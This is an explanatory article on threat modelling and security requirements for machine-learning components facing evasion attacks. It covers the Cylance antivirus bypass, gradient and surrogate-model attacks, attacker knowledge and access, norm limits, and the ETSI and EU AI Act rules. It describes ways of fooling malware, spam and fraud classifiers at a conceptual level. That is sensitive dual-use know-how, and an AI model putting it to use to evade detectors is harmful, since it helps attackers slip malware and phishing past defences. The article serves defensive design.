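# Threat modelling for evasion attacks in the security requirements of machine-learning components

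## What evasion attacks are and where security requirements come from

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model misclassifies it. Spammers do this when they reword a message until a filter delivers it, and malware authors do it when they pad a program until an antivirus product lets it run. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how, so that its security requirements cover those attacks from the start.

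In a well-documented evasion from 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to score programs from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how they first changed one byte of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords from Windows machines. The product still caught it, with a score of −852. They then appended text strings from the video game Rocket League to the file, which raised the score to 999, and the tool still ran. The same strings worked on close to 90% of a sample of 384 malicious files. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a software-flaw notice from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a reported success rate of about 85% and Cylance's own internal figure of 50%.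 Even a 50% success rate would help an attacker a good deal, because malware that the product already detects becomes usable again with no rewriting and very little skill.

### Scores, thresholds and chosen inputs

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input. Most classifiers compute a number first and compare it with a threshold. In the notation of Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they reposted in 2017, the score is g(x), and the classifier labels the input x malicious when g(x) is zero or more and legitimate when it is below zero. (Cylance's scale ran the other way, with high scores for benign files.)

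Such a classifier can flag a legitimate input, which is a false alarm, or pass a malicious one, which is a miss. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter mail filter, for example, stops more malware but also holds back more invoices. In an evasion attack on a filter, somebody deliberately causes a miss, so ordinary accuracy figures are a poor guide to such attacks.

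Developers usually measure accuracy on examples drawn from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. A model that gets 99 in 100 of those right should do about as well on future inputs if they also come from that source. Biggio and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in security work, because an adversary alters the inputs in response to the classifier. The 1% error rate is how often a randomly picked input is misclassified, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who searches for misclassified inputs and can send one to a million people.

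Classifiers make mistakes that attackers can find partly because training data are sparse in places. Where a model has had few examples, training does little to determine the value of g, so the score may be wrong. However, Biggio and colleagues observed that an attacker's search that enters such a region may get stuck on an input the classifier still flags. They added a term to the attack that pulls it towards regions full of known legitimate examples, since imitating ordinary inputs is more dependable than producing strange ones.

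The Rocket League strings are a crude imitation of this kind. They also exploited a weakness in Cylance's model, which turned each program into 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text strings in the file. Strings may well help to separate benign programs from malicious ones in a training set, but they do not make a program harmless, and anyone can add them. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had put the game on an exception list after false alarms and then retrained the model, which would explain the bias towards the game's strings.

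### The definition in symbols

Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, where d belongs to a permitted set D.

The altered input x + d is an adversarial example. For a malware filter with two labels, the condition means that the filter labels a malicious file as benign. With more than two labels, the attacker may accept any wrong label or want a specific one, t. For example, an attacker might want a car's camera to read a stop sign as "speed limit". The condition then becomes f(x + d) = t.

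Most of the difficulty is in defining D. Without it, the problem is trivial and meaningless, because an attacker could replace the malware with a harmless file, for which "benign" is the correct label. D must therefore contain only changes that the attacker can make and that leave the correct label unchanged. For example, spam has to stay readable, and malware still has to do its damage. For malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues treat removing content as infeasible, so the attacker can only add content, and the counts of certain features can only increase. For photographs, researchers often define D as a limit on how much the pixel values may change.

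The attacker lowers g(x + d) as far as possible while keeping the size of d under some maximum. A sensible attacker aims for a confident mistake, because the defender could undo one that barely crosses the threshold by shifting the threshold slightly. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, criticises the widespread idea that an adversarial example has to be a minimal, barely visible change. Minimal changes are useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but a security assessment should assume that an attacker who may alter fifty words will alter all fifty, since the attacker has no reason to stop sooner. Engineers can then repeat the attack with larger allowances to see how quickly performance falls.

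Evasion attacks, which change neither the training data nor the model, are easy to confuse with several other attacks on learned components. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Data poisoning alters the training data, so that the model learns something wrong before anyone uses it. Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, recovers information about the model, such as its weights or architecture. Privacy attacks on the training data recover facts about it, such as whether it included a particular patient's record.

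### Threat models and security requirements in ordinary software

A security requirement states what a system must withstand, precisely enough for someone to test it. Most such requirements protect the confidentiality of data, its integrity (only the right people can change it) or the availability of a service. For example, a payroll website may have the requirement that only an employee and the payroll office can read that employee's payslips. An attacker might log in as one employee and edit the number at the end of the web address to fetch a colleague's payslip. Identifying this threat makes the requirement specific enough for developers to add a check to every request, and for a tester to try the attack and confirm that the site refuses.

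*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes threat modelling as a technique for analysing security requirements systematically. Its most common outline, set out in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, has four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The security consultant Adam Shostack writes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) that these questions organise most modern threat modelling. The written threat model records what the system protects, who may attack it, what the attackers know and can do, and how they would attack.

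"What can go wrong" is an open-ended question, and engineers often use a checklist to get started. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, whose initials stand for six classes of threat:

- spoofing, or posing as another person or system
- tampering, or altering data or code without permission
- repudiation, or denying an action afterwards
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that nobody granted

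A team goes through the system part by part and asks which of the six STRIDE threat types could occur there. The payslip trick comes up under information disclosure. STRIDE tends to produce long lists with many irrelevant entries, and completing a list does not prove that the team has thought of everything. Evasion also fits STRIDE awkwardly, because the sender of an email is entitled to choose its words, so including odd ones is not tampering in the usual sense. Practitioners have had to adapt the method for machine learning.

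Engineers cannot tell which of a component's mistakes are vulnerabilities until they have said what it must withstand, because a flaw is only a security flaw relative to some policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) adopts CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether or not anyone has written the policy down. A photo album that labels a husky as a wolf violates no policy, but the same sort of error in a malware filter may let an intruder into a company.

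### Why a learned component strains the method

The payslip flaw was a missing check, and adding the check fixed it. Cylance's engineers had no equivalent coding error to correct, because the code that read the strings worked as intended and the network computed the score that its training had led it to compute. Within three days of learning of the problem, the company instead changed the file parser to look for signs of manipulation, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

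Cylance declared the vulnerability fully remediated. CERT/CC did not accept that. Its analysts expected the patch to block the particular strings and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". They reasoned by analogy with neural networks that researchers had fooled in face recognition and driving, and they admitted that they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. Some support for their caution came that September, when Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. (It could not check the business edition, which Cylance said it had fixed.)

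In March 2020 CERT/CC went further and issued a notice that wasn't about a particular product. It described misclassification as a vulnerability in the algorithm, affecting neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. According to the notice, an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool it, and in known cases this took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, and surrounding the model with other defences. It also had no vendor to notify, which is one way such flaws don't fit the usual process of reporting and patching. Spring and Householder, who helped write both notices, explored this mismatch by asking what would happen if machine-learning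 flaws received CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers used for ordinary software flaws.

"Always" is probably too strong. Formal verification and certified methods can sometimes prove that no change within a small, well-defined D will alter a model's answer on a given input, though NIST lists heavy computation and lower accuracy among their drawbacks. NIST's 2025 assessment is otherwise close to CERT/CC's. Many defences are empirical, adopted because they seem to work, and new attacks may break them. NIST also describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A requirement such as "the filter shall resist evasion" is therefore inadequate, because nobody could build or test such a filter. A usable requirement has to name the changes the attacker may make and the failure rate the organisation will accept.

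### From reacting to attacks to simulating them

Researchers studied evasion attacks long before deep learning made them widely known. NIST traces the work to a theoretical study by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to studies of attacks on spam filters in 2004 by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek. Those filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added the weights up. A spammer could misspell the words that counted most heavily against the message and add words typical of legitimate mail, starting with the largest weights to change as little as possible. Defenders responded by training filters with more even weights, which forced the spammer to alter more words.

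For a while, many people hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the complexity of the nonlinear model. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, refuted that explanation with a simple procedure. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the direction in which small changes to the input change the score fastest. The attacker then takes a small step that lowers the score, moves the input back into the permitted set if it has left it, and repeats until the score stops improving. This procedure evaded both support vector machines (a common type of classifier at the time) and small neural networks. It also worked for an attacker who could not see the target and trained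 a surrogate model on similar data. Szegedy and colleagues independently found much the same weakness in image-recognition networks while trying to understand what the networks had learned.

The models behind these results are outdated, and tests on a single-layer network from 2013 don't show what a current filter can withstand. The 0.025% figure is still worth remembering because it misled the researchers who reported it. As Biggio and Roli explain, the attack was in effect suited to linear classifiers, so its failure against a nonlinear one showed very little.

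*Wild Patterns* uses image spam to argue for considering attackers at the design stage. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added noise to the images, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features. Biggio and Roli call this the reactive cycle, in which the attacker studies the defence and evades it, then the designer studies the new attack and repairs the defence.

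Attackers still use old tricks to evade email filters. Microsoft (2026) reported a phishing campaign that split words such as "funding" with invisible characters, so that the recipient read the word normally while a filter might fail to match it. Detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, and later peaked at 2.37 million. According to the company, layers that did not depend on spotting the characters flagged over 99% of the messages, so the counts are better evidence that the trick was easy to attempt than that it worked. The senders largely dropped the trick after mid-May but continued the campaign. Attackers have also returned to adding innocent words. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes retail-themed phishing emails padded with hidden stories and notes, full of words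 like "puppy" and "training", to sway both older filters and ones built on language models. Barracuda, which sells email security, counts over a million such messages since April but does not say how many got through.

In the proactive cycle, the designer identifies the relevant threats before release, simulates the attacks, devises countermeasures where the results call for them, and repeats the process. A purely reactive designer has no protection against an attack nobody has used yet, and learns about each one from its victims. The proactive cycle is weakest at the simulation step, because simulating the wrong attacker can give false reassurance, as it did when Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector. Biggio and Roli therefore want the designer to begin with an explicit model of the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to change its inputs, and to derive the simulated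 attacks from that model.

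## When the analysis is done, by whom, and which rules ask for it

Modelling an attacker takes time, and many learned components have no attacker worth modelling. Teams therefore need a quick way to decide whether evasion belongs in a system's security analysis. If it does, they should start modelling it before they finalize the system's inputs and outputs, because some of those choices are hard to reverse.

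### Deciding whether evasion is in scope

Three questions settle most cases:

- Would anyone gain from a wrong output?
- Can that person influence the input?
- Does the output trigger an action?

Evasion is in scope if all three answers are yes. If any answer is clearly no, the team can leave evasion out, provided it records the reason.

A bank's fraud detector passes this test. A thief with stolen card details gains when the model labels a purchase as legitimate. The thief also chooses the shop, the amount and the time, which are probably among the model's inputs. The bank releases the money based on the label.

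A model that predicts when a factory's pump needs new bearings does not need an evasion analysis. Its output triggers an action, since a technician replaces the bearings, but outsiders cannot reach the vibration sensors it reads, which are bolted to the pump. It is also hard to think of anyone who would gain from a badly timed repair, and a saboteur who reached the pump could simply break it. The factory may still have to protect its network and its training data, which are separate problems.

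The answers can change when the use changes. Suppose the pump's manufacturer starts leasing pumps and charging customers for the wear the model estimates. A customer now has a reason to make a worn pump look healthy, and can tamper with it because it is on site.

The question about influence is easy to get wrong. *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer whose company gave clients access to its models through an API, which lets other software submit inputs and receive answers. The engineer believed that adversarial examples were possible only if someone broke into the company's own servers, but any client could have sent them through the API without seeing the model. Even when the answer to this question is yes, an attack may still be difficult. Grosse and colleagues (2024) found that researchers often assume more access than real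 attackers have.

### Before the design is fixed

The scope test belongs in the project proposal, while the organisation is still deciding whether to use a learned component. Threat modelling can begin with the first sketch of the architecture, and the security requirements should be ready before anyone collects data or trains a model. The team tests the component against these requirements before release, and returns to the threat model whenever the system changes. A guide to securing AI systems from ETSI (2025), a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, includes the example of a fraud detector. The detector's developers should reconsider evasion when they change the features or the detection threshold, or load new tables of risky locations.

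Four choices deserve particular attention at the start:

| Choice | Why it is costly to change later | What data scientists can work out | What security engineers can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The hardware is already installed | How much a second sensor would improve accuracy | Whether one attacker could fool both sensors |
| Features | A replacement may need data that nobody kept | How much accuracy depends on each feature | Which features an attacker can alter, and at what cost |
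| Exposed scores | Customers' software may rely on them | Whether a plain yes or no would serve honest users | What an attacker could learn from each answer |
| Fallback | It needs staff, procedures and time to respond | How many inputs the model is unsure about | Whether an attacker could flood or bypass it |

Suppose the bank's data scientists find that the shop's description of a purchase makes the fraud detector more accurate. A security engineer might point out that a thief who runs a fake shop can write anything in that description. Before training, the team can easily drop this feature and look for one that is harder to fake, such as how long the customer has used the delivery address. After release, the team would have to retrain the model and check the false alarms again, and it might find that nobody had stored the address history. Cylance made such a change within days, though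 CERT/CC doubted that it was enough.

An attacker who can see a model's scores can check whether the last change helped, as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance's. A bank that gives shops only "approve" or "decline" from the beginning reveals much less. If the bank offers a detailed score and withdraws it two years later, it may break software that shops have built around the score.

The fallback is what the system does with an input it cannot classify safely. The bank could ask the customer to confirm a doubtful payment by phone, but only if it has the customer's current number and the shop's terminal can wait for the reply. Making the model better at recognising suspicious purchases is of little use if the payment system cannot delay them.

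### Who does the work

Security engineers know how attackers behave, what other routes lead into the system and how the organisation responds to incidents. They may not know that a small change in one feature can reverse a model's classification. Data scientists can test for this and simulate attacks on the model, but they tend to judge it by its average accuracy. Whoever is responsible for the product should decide how much fraud the bank will tolerate to avoid turning away honest customers, rather than either group alone.

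This cooperation seems to be uncommon. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, several of whom had no contact with their company's security specialists. One, who worked in banking, said of the two teams, "we live in two different sets of worlds". Data scientists and the engineers who supplied their data also knew little about each other's work. When asked who would be responsible for defending a model, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the company's owner. A team can avoid some of this confusion by making one named person responsible for the threat model and requiring both machine-learning and security staff to approve it.

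Many organisations buy their models, so the work is also divided between supplier and buyer. ETSI distinguishes developers, who create or adapt an AI system, from system operators, who deploy it, although one company can be both. A bank that buys a fraud detector may not know which features it uses or how the supplier trained it. The developer should therefore tell the bank which threats remain unresolved, so that the bank can include them in its own threat model. In ETSI's example, a fraud detector has some remaining evasion risk, and the operator would address it by monitoring inputs for suspicious patterns.

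### What the rules require

The most detailed set of requirements is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. ETSI adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It is nevertheless voluntary, unless a law or contract obliges an organisation to follow it. For those who do follow it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Five of its thirteen principles matter most here:

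- **Principle 1, awareness.** Security training shall include AI security and shall suit each person's role.
- **Principle 2, secure design.** When deciding whether to create an AI system, developers or operators shall document its purpose, its security risks and their plans for mitigating them. They shall also ensure that it can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure".
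- **Principle 3, threats and risks.** Developers and operators shall analyse threats and manage risks, and shall repeat the process when they introduce or change a setting.
- **Principle 4, human responsibility.** Designers should make human oversight possible. If they rely on it to control a risk, they shall build and verify technical measures that support it.
- **Principle 9, testing.** Developers shall subject whatever they release to security testing, and operators shall test before deployment. Both should use independent testers.

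Evasion falls under principle 2, since ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model err with specially crafted inputs. Principle 3 recommends that threat modelling cover, for example, data poisoning and two privacy attacks on training data, but it does not mention evasion. A team that copied those examples into a template could miss it. ETSI's guide to an earlier version of the standard names evasion in both the design and the threat modelling of the fraud detector.

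The standard's use of "withstand" does not set a required level of robustness, because the standard specifies neither the attacks nor an acceptable failure rate. Operators may weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk, and ETSI accepts that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls. A companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, a site that carries UK government notices. Without agreed tests, two suppliers could both claim to meet principle 2 after trying very different attacks.

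The EU AI Act is binding and explicitly covers evasion. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Article 15(5) goes further than the duty in Article 9 to identify and analyse foreseeable risks, because a provider who analysed evasion thoroughly but did nothing about it would not comply. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which leaves much of the detail to standards and regulators.

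Article 15(5) does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. As Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains, the delay gives the standards committee time to finish. Once the Official Journal has published the standards, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding obligations.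 A team designing a recruitment tool in December 2026 may well release it after 2 December 2027, so it has good reason to plan for Article 15(5) now.

Several common targets of evasion are outside Annex III. It excludes financial fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, excludes systems that only verify people's claimed identities, and does not list ordinary spam and malware filters. It does cover tools that rank job applications, which an applicant might try to fool by hiding keywords in white text. The explicit mention of deceptive inputs suggests that lawmakers meant to include such tricks, although the words "unauthorised third parties" fit awkwardly, since the applicant is entitled to submit a CV.

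Cars have their own rules. UN Regulation No. 155, which is binding on new cars in the EU, requires a manufacturer to carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of each vehicle type, treat the risks and test its security measures. An authority checks this before approving the vehicle. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate for a camera that reads road signs, and it is debatable whether a sticker on a sign counts as a cyber threat to the vehicle. Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, but EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write future vehicle rules.

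NIST's guidance is voluntary. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST recommends that organisations evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems. Its 2025 taxonomy describes evasion attacks and possible defences in more detail but doesn't prescribe a level of protection. ETSI's standard cites the older 2023 edition of this taxonomy. Certification schemes for biometric products set numerical pass marks, but for most other systems the team has to choose its own.

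### How often practitioners do it

Interviews and small surveys suggest that few teams analyse attacks on their models, but none of these studies is suited to estimating what proportion do. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) drew on interviews with 28 organisations and concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems, detect attacks or respond to them. Microsoft, where the researchers worked, had issued threat-modelling guidance for machine learning in 2019, but most organisations did not yet know how to use it.

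Three years later, nearly half of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed had not heard of attacks on machine learning as a subject. Only one had implemented a defence, only one had deliberately checked a model for weaknesses to such attacks, and none monitored a model for them. These figures cover poisoning and data theft as well as evasion. The researchers recruited through a freelancing website and warned against generalising from the sample.

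The most recent study does not show whether matters have improved. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. They recruited some of them at a 2023 conference, so the answers are probably older than the publication date suggests. Five of the 12 said they had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who answered a question about which attack on neural networks seemed most plausible to them, five chose poisoned training data, two altered inputs and one reverse engineering of the model.

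Kakkad and colleagues also found that people with a background in security worried more about such attacks, whereas a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This fits the earlier interviews, but it is weak evidence. The contrast rests on a very small difference between the p-values for work experience (0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning), and the study had 12 respondents and made several comparisons.

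The interviews are more useful for explaining why practitioners give the threat a low priority. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants regarded security as a separate field, or assumed the security team's ordinary protections would be enough. Clients and managers rarely asked for defences, and projects had tight deadlines. One participant said adequate expertise would cost millions of dollars a year. Others objected that defences can make a model less accurate, and one who worked on financial models said the bank would not accept the resulting losses. Kakkad and colleagues' respondents were also worried about accuracy, and about two thirds of them thought security practices could affect it.

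Some of this neglect may be reasonable. At least six of the 21 interviewees worked on forecasts of sales, finances, logistics or the economy, and many such systems would fail the scope test because no outsider can both alter the inputs and benefit from the error. The one participant who recalled an assignment that explicitly covered attacks on models worked for a defence contractor and said that the team saw them "all the time". The engineer with the public API also decided that the threat was small, but that decision rested on a mistake about who could influence the input.

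## Mapping the system and describing the attacker

Once a team decides that evasion is in scope, it draws a diagram of the system and then describes the attacker. The diagram comes first because it shows where an outsider's data enters the system and what the outsider can learn from the output.

### Drawing the data flows

A data flow diagram shows the processes, data stores, outside parties and data flows in a system. Its trust boundaries mark where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, for example from the internet to a company's servers. A whiteboard is enough for drawing the diagram, though some teams use a program such as Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool.

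It is tempting to draw a learned component as one box labelled "model". However, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, stress that the model is only one part of a machine-learning system. An input usually passes through a chain like this:

raw input → preprocessing → features → model → score → threshold → action → feedback

Preprocessing converts the raw input into a standard form, for example by shrinking a photograph or unpacking a compressed file. Further code extracts the features, which are the numbers the model takes as input. The system acts after applying the threshold, and the attacker may see some effect of that action.

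Each stage needs its own place in the diagram, because an attacker may not have to fool the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the code that resizes images, in which the attacker prepares a picture that turns into a different one when resized. The model labels the resized picture correctly, but that label is wrong for the original. Some inputs never reach the model. For example, many network intrusion detectors send traffic that matches a known attack down a route that uses no machine learning.

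The diagram should also include the parts that build and store the model. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 components of a typical production system, including a feature store, a repository of trained models and a performance monitor. An attacker who can read the repository can copy the model and practise evasion on it in private.

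Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* maps Husky AI, its author's hobby project for recognising photographs of huskies. It lists the system's main assets, including the training images, the stored model, the access keys and the public web interface that returns predictions. Reviewing these assets revealed that the web interface had no limit on how often a visitor could use it, so an attacker could keep submitting altered images until one worked.

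### An invented mail gateway

Suppose that a company's mail gateway checks 1,000,000 attachments a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its data flows are as follows:

1. A sender outside the company emails an attachment, which crosses a trust boundary when the gateway accepts it.
2. Preprocessing code identifies the file type and unpacks any archive.
3. Feature code records facts about the file, such as its size and the text strings and scripts in it. It also looks up how often the sender has written to the company before.
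4. The model computes a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious).
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the gateway moves the attachment to a quarantine store and tells nobody. Otherwise it delivers the attachment to the recipient's mailbox.
6. The recipient opens the mailbox and sees what has arrived.
7. The company's analysts label a sample of attachments, and the company uses these to retrain the model.

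If a stricter threshold made the gateway wrongly block 1% of the 999,000 legitimate attachments, staff would lose 9,990 files a day, about ten times the number of malicious ones.

Suppose an attacker has the password to a former contractor's mailbox that nobody closed. The attacker can send an attachment to this mailbox from outside and check whether it arrives. Step 6 therefore carries information back across the trust boundary. A team that assumed all recipients were honest employees would leave this flow out of the diagram and conclude that senders get no feedback.

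Data that has crossed a trust boundary is also less trustworthy here than in most software. Once an ordinary program has checked that a date is valid, the rest of the program can usually rely on it. The gateway can check that a PDF is well formed, but the sender still chose every string in it, and those strings influence the score. The team should therefore mark each feature with the party who controls it. The sender controls the file's size and strings. The sender's history comes from the gateway's own records and is harder to fake, although a patient attacker could build up a good one by sending harmless files for a few weeks.

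### When the attacker cannot see the verdict

Some systems do not show their output directly to outsiders. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when the people whose behaviour it assesses cannot readily observe how it works. An intrusion detector on a company network is a typical example. It may raise an alarm that an analyst reads hours later, and the analyst may block a machine or do nothing. An attacker on the network may not know whether anything happened, or why.

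Such an attacker has to rely on indirect signs. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give the example of malware that stops contacting its operator, which suggests that a defender has found it. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) assumes an attacker who can send test traffic to an intrusion detector unnoticed and infer the verdict from delays and changes in responsiveness. In practice, a slow reply may only mean that a server is busy, so the attacker would have to repeat many tests to learn much.

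Systems can also reveal more than their designers intended. Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. Eykholt and colleagues recount that researchers at Silent Break Security sent the service many emails, collected the outputs and used them to train a surrogate model. The researchers then designed emails that fooled the surrogate and used those emails to evade Proofpoint's detector. A data flow diagram should therefore show everywhere the system writes a score, including headers, logs and error messages.

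The contractor's mailbox gives clearer feedback than an intrusion detector, but it is still imperfect. An attachment may fail to arrive because another check stopped it or because the mail is late. The attacker can reduce this doubt by sending harmless attachments from the same address for comparison, though this takes more messages and more time.

### Goal, knowledge and access

Biggio and Roli's model of the attacker covers goal, knowledge and capabilities. For evasion, it helps to expand these three categories to five by dividing capabilities into access, permitted changes and query budget, because a defender can often restrict one without affecting the others.

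The **goal** should include both the wrong output the attacker wants and what they gain from it, so "fool the gateway" is too vague. An attacker who wants to infect a payroll clerk's computer needs to get only one malicious attachment through, but the clerk must also find it convincing enough to open. An attacker who wants to make the gateway useless might instead cause thousands of false alarms, which Bitton and colleagues treat as a separate threat.

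Bitton and colleagues rank attackers by their **knowledge** of the system. The most informed attacker knows the training data, the algorithm, its settings and the finished model. Less informed attackers know only the algorithm, or only the statistical properties of the data. The least informed attacker knows only the task, such as sorting attachments into safe and unsafe.

**Access** is what the attacker can obtain or interact with. Bitton and colleagues define eleven kinds, and five of them matter most for evasion:

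| Access | What the attacker can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Model (AC2) | Use the exact model | Someone who steals the gateway's model file |
| Surrogate data (AC8) | Use data that resemble the training data | Anyone who collects malware and ordinary documents |
| Score-based queries (AC9) | Submit inputs and see the scores | A sender who has a mailbox, if the gateway writes scores in headers |
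| Decision-based queries (AC10) | Submit inputs and see only the decision | A sender who has a mailbox at the company |
| Sensor data (AC11) | Alter what a sensor measures | Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign in view of a car |

An attacker who sees scores can tell whether each change helped, as Skylight Cyber could, but one who sees only decisions often cannot. If changing one string lowers an attachment's score from 0.93 to 0.91 and the threshold is 0.5, the second attacker learns only that the gateway blocked both versions. Decision-based methods therefore often work near the threshold, where a small change can alter the verdict. NIST describes one that takes random steps along the boundary between the two verdicts.

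A transfer attack uses adversarial examples prepared on a surrogate model, so it needs less contact with the target. Bitton and colleagues point out that very limited query access is enough if the attacker knows the task and can get suitable data. Removing scores from the headers would therefore make one kind of attack harder without preventing others.

Many researchers reduce all this to "white-box", for an attacker who knows the model in full, and "black-box", for one who sees at most its outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues found that published studies use these words inconsistently. One study applies "white-box" to an attacker with no access to the training data, while another calls nearly the same attacker "gray-box". Attackers described as black-box range from those who know nothing to those who own models trained for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping the terms and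 stating what the attacker knows about each component. They would also replace the word "access" with something more precise, because permission to read the training data is very different from permission to change it.

### Numerical limits on change

The permitted changes are the set D in the definition of an evasion attack. For images, the limit is usually on either the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes four pixel values by 3, −4, 0 and 0, the L-infinity norm is 4 and the L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5.

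The choice of norm determines which attacks count. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. Each value lies between 0 and 255. Compare two changes to such an image:

| Change | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8 | 8 | 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443 |
| The three values of one pixel by 100 | 100 | 100 × √3 ≈ 173 |

An L-infinity limit of 8, which Eykholt and colleagues used in their experiments, allows faint noise over the whole image but forbids a single bright pixel. An L2 limit of 200 does the reverse. A person would probably recognise the image in both cases, so neither limit closely matches what people can see.

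Norms fit files less well. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while appending a megabyte of text may not affect it. The Rocket League strings that fooled Cylance's product were a large change by any numerical measure, and the malware still worked. Many detectors also use features that are 1 if something is present and 0 if it is absent. Any change to such features has an L-infinity norm of 1, and its L2 norm is the square root of the number of features changed. A limit of 5 on the L2 norm would let the attacker alter up to 25 features, whether or not the resulting file could run.

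Many small changes to a road sign that work on a computer do not survive in the street. A printer may not reproduce faint noise, and a camera sees the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. NIST notes that physical attacks have to withstand all of these. Attackers can test designs on many simulated views and choose one that works across them. They can also use large stickers, since drivers are used to seeing dirt and graffiti on signs. A sensible limit for a sign would therefore specify the area that stickers may cover and the distances at which the attack must work.

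### From changed features to changed objects

The gradient method from 2013 produces a list of feature values that would fool the classifier, but an attacker has to send an actual file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why turning one into the other is difficult. Let z be a file and x its features. The attacker would like a new file z′ with features x + d. For software there is usually no formula that converts features back into a file, so the attacker has to edit the file and see what comes out. The result is typically

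features of z′ = x + d + e,

where e stands for the side effects of the edit. For example, suppose that an attacker wants an app to have the feature "uses the map service". Adding the call to the map service means adding valid settings for it and the code libraries it depends on, and these may alter other features. The side effects can move the score in either direction, and the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance.

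Pierazzi and colleagues propose four constraints that any attack on real objects should state:

- **Available transformations.** These are the edits that the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing any.
- **Preserved semantics.** The object must still do what the attacker needs, and the attacker should have tests to check this.
- **Plausibility.** The object should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
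- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive processing that involves no machine learning. One earlier attack only added entries to the list of permissions that an Android app requests, and a defender could remove the entries by looking for permissions that the app never uses.

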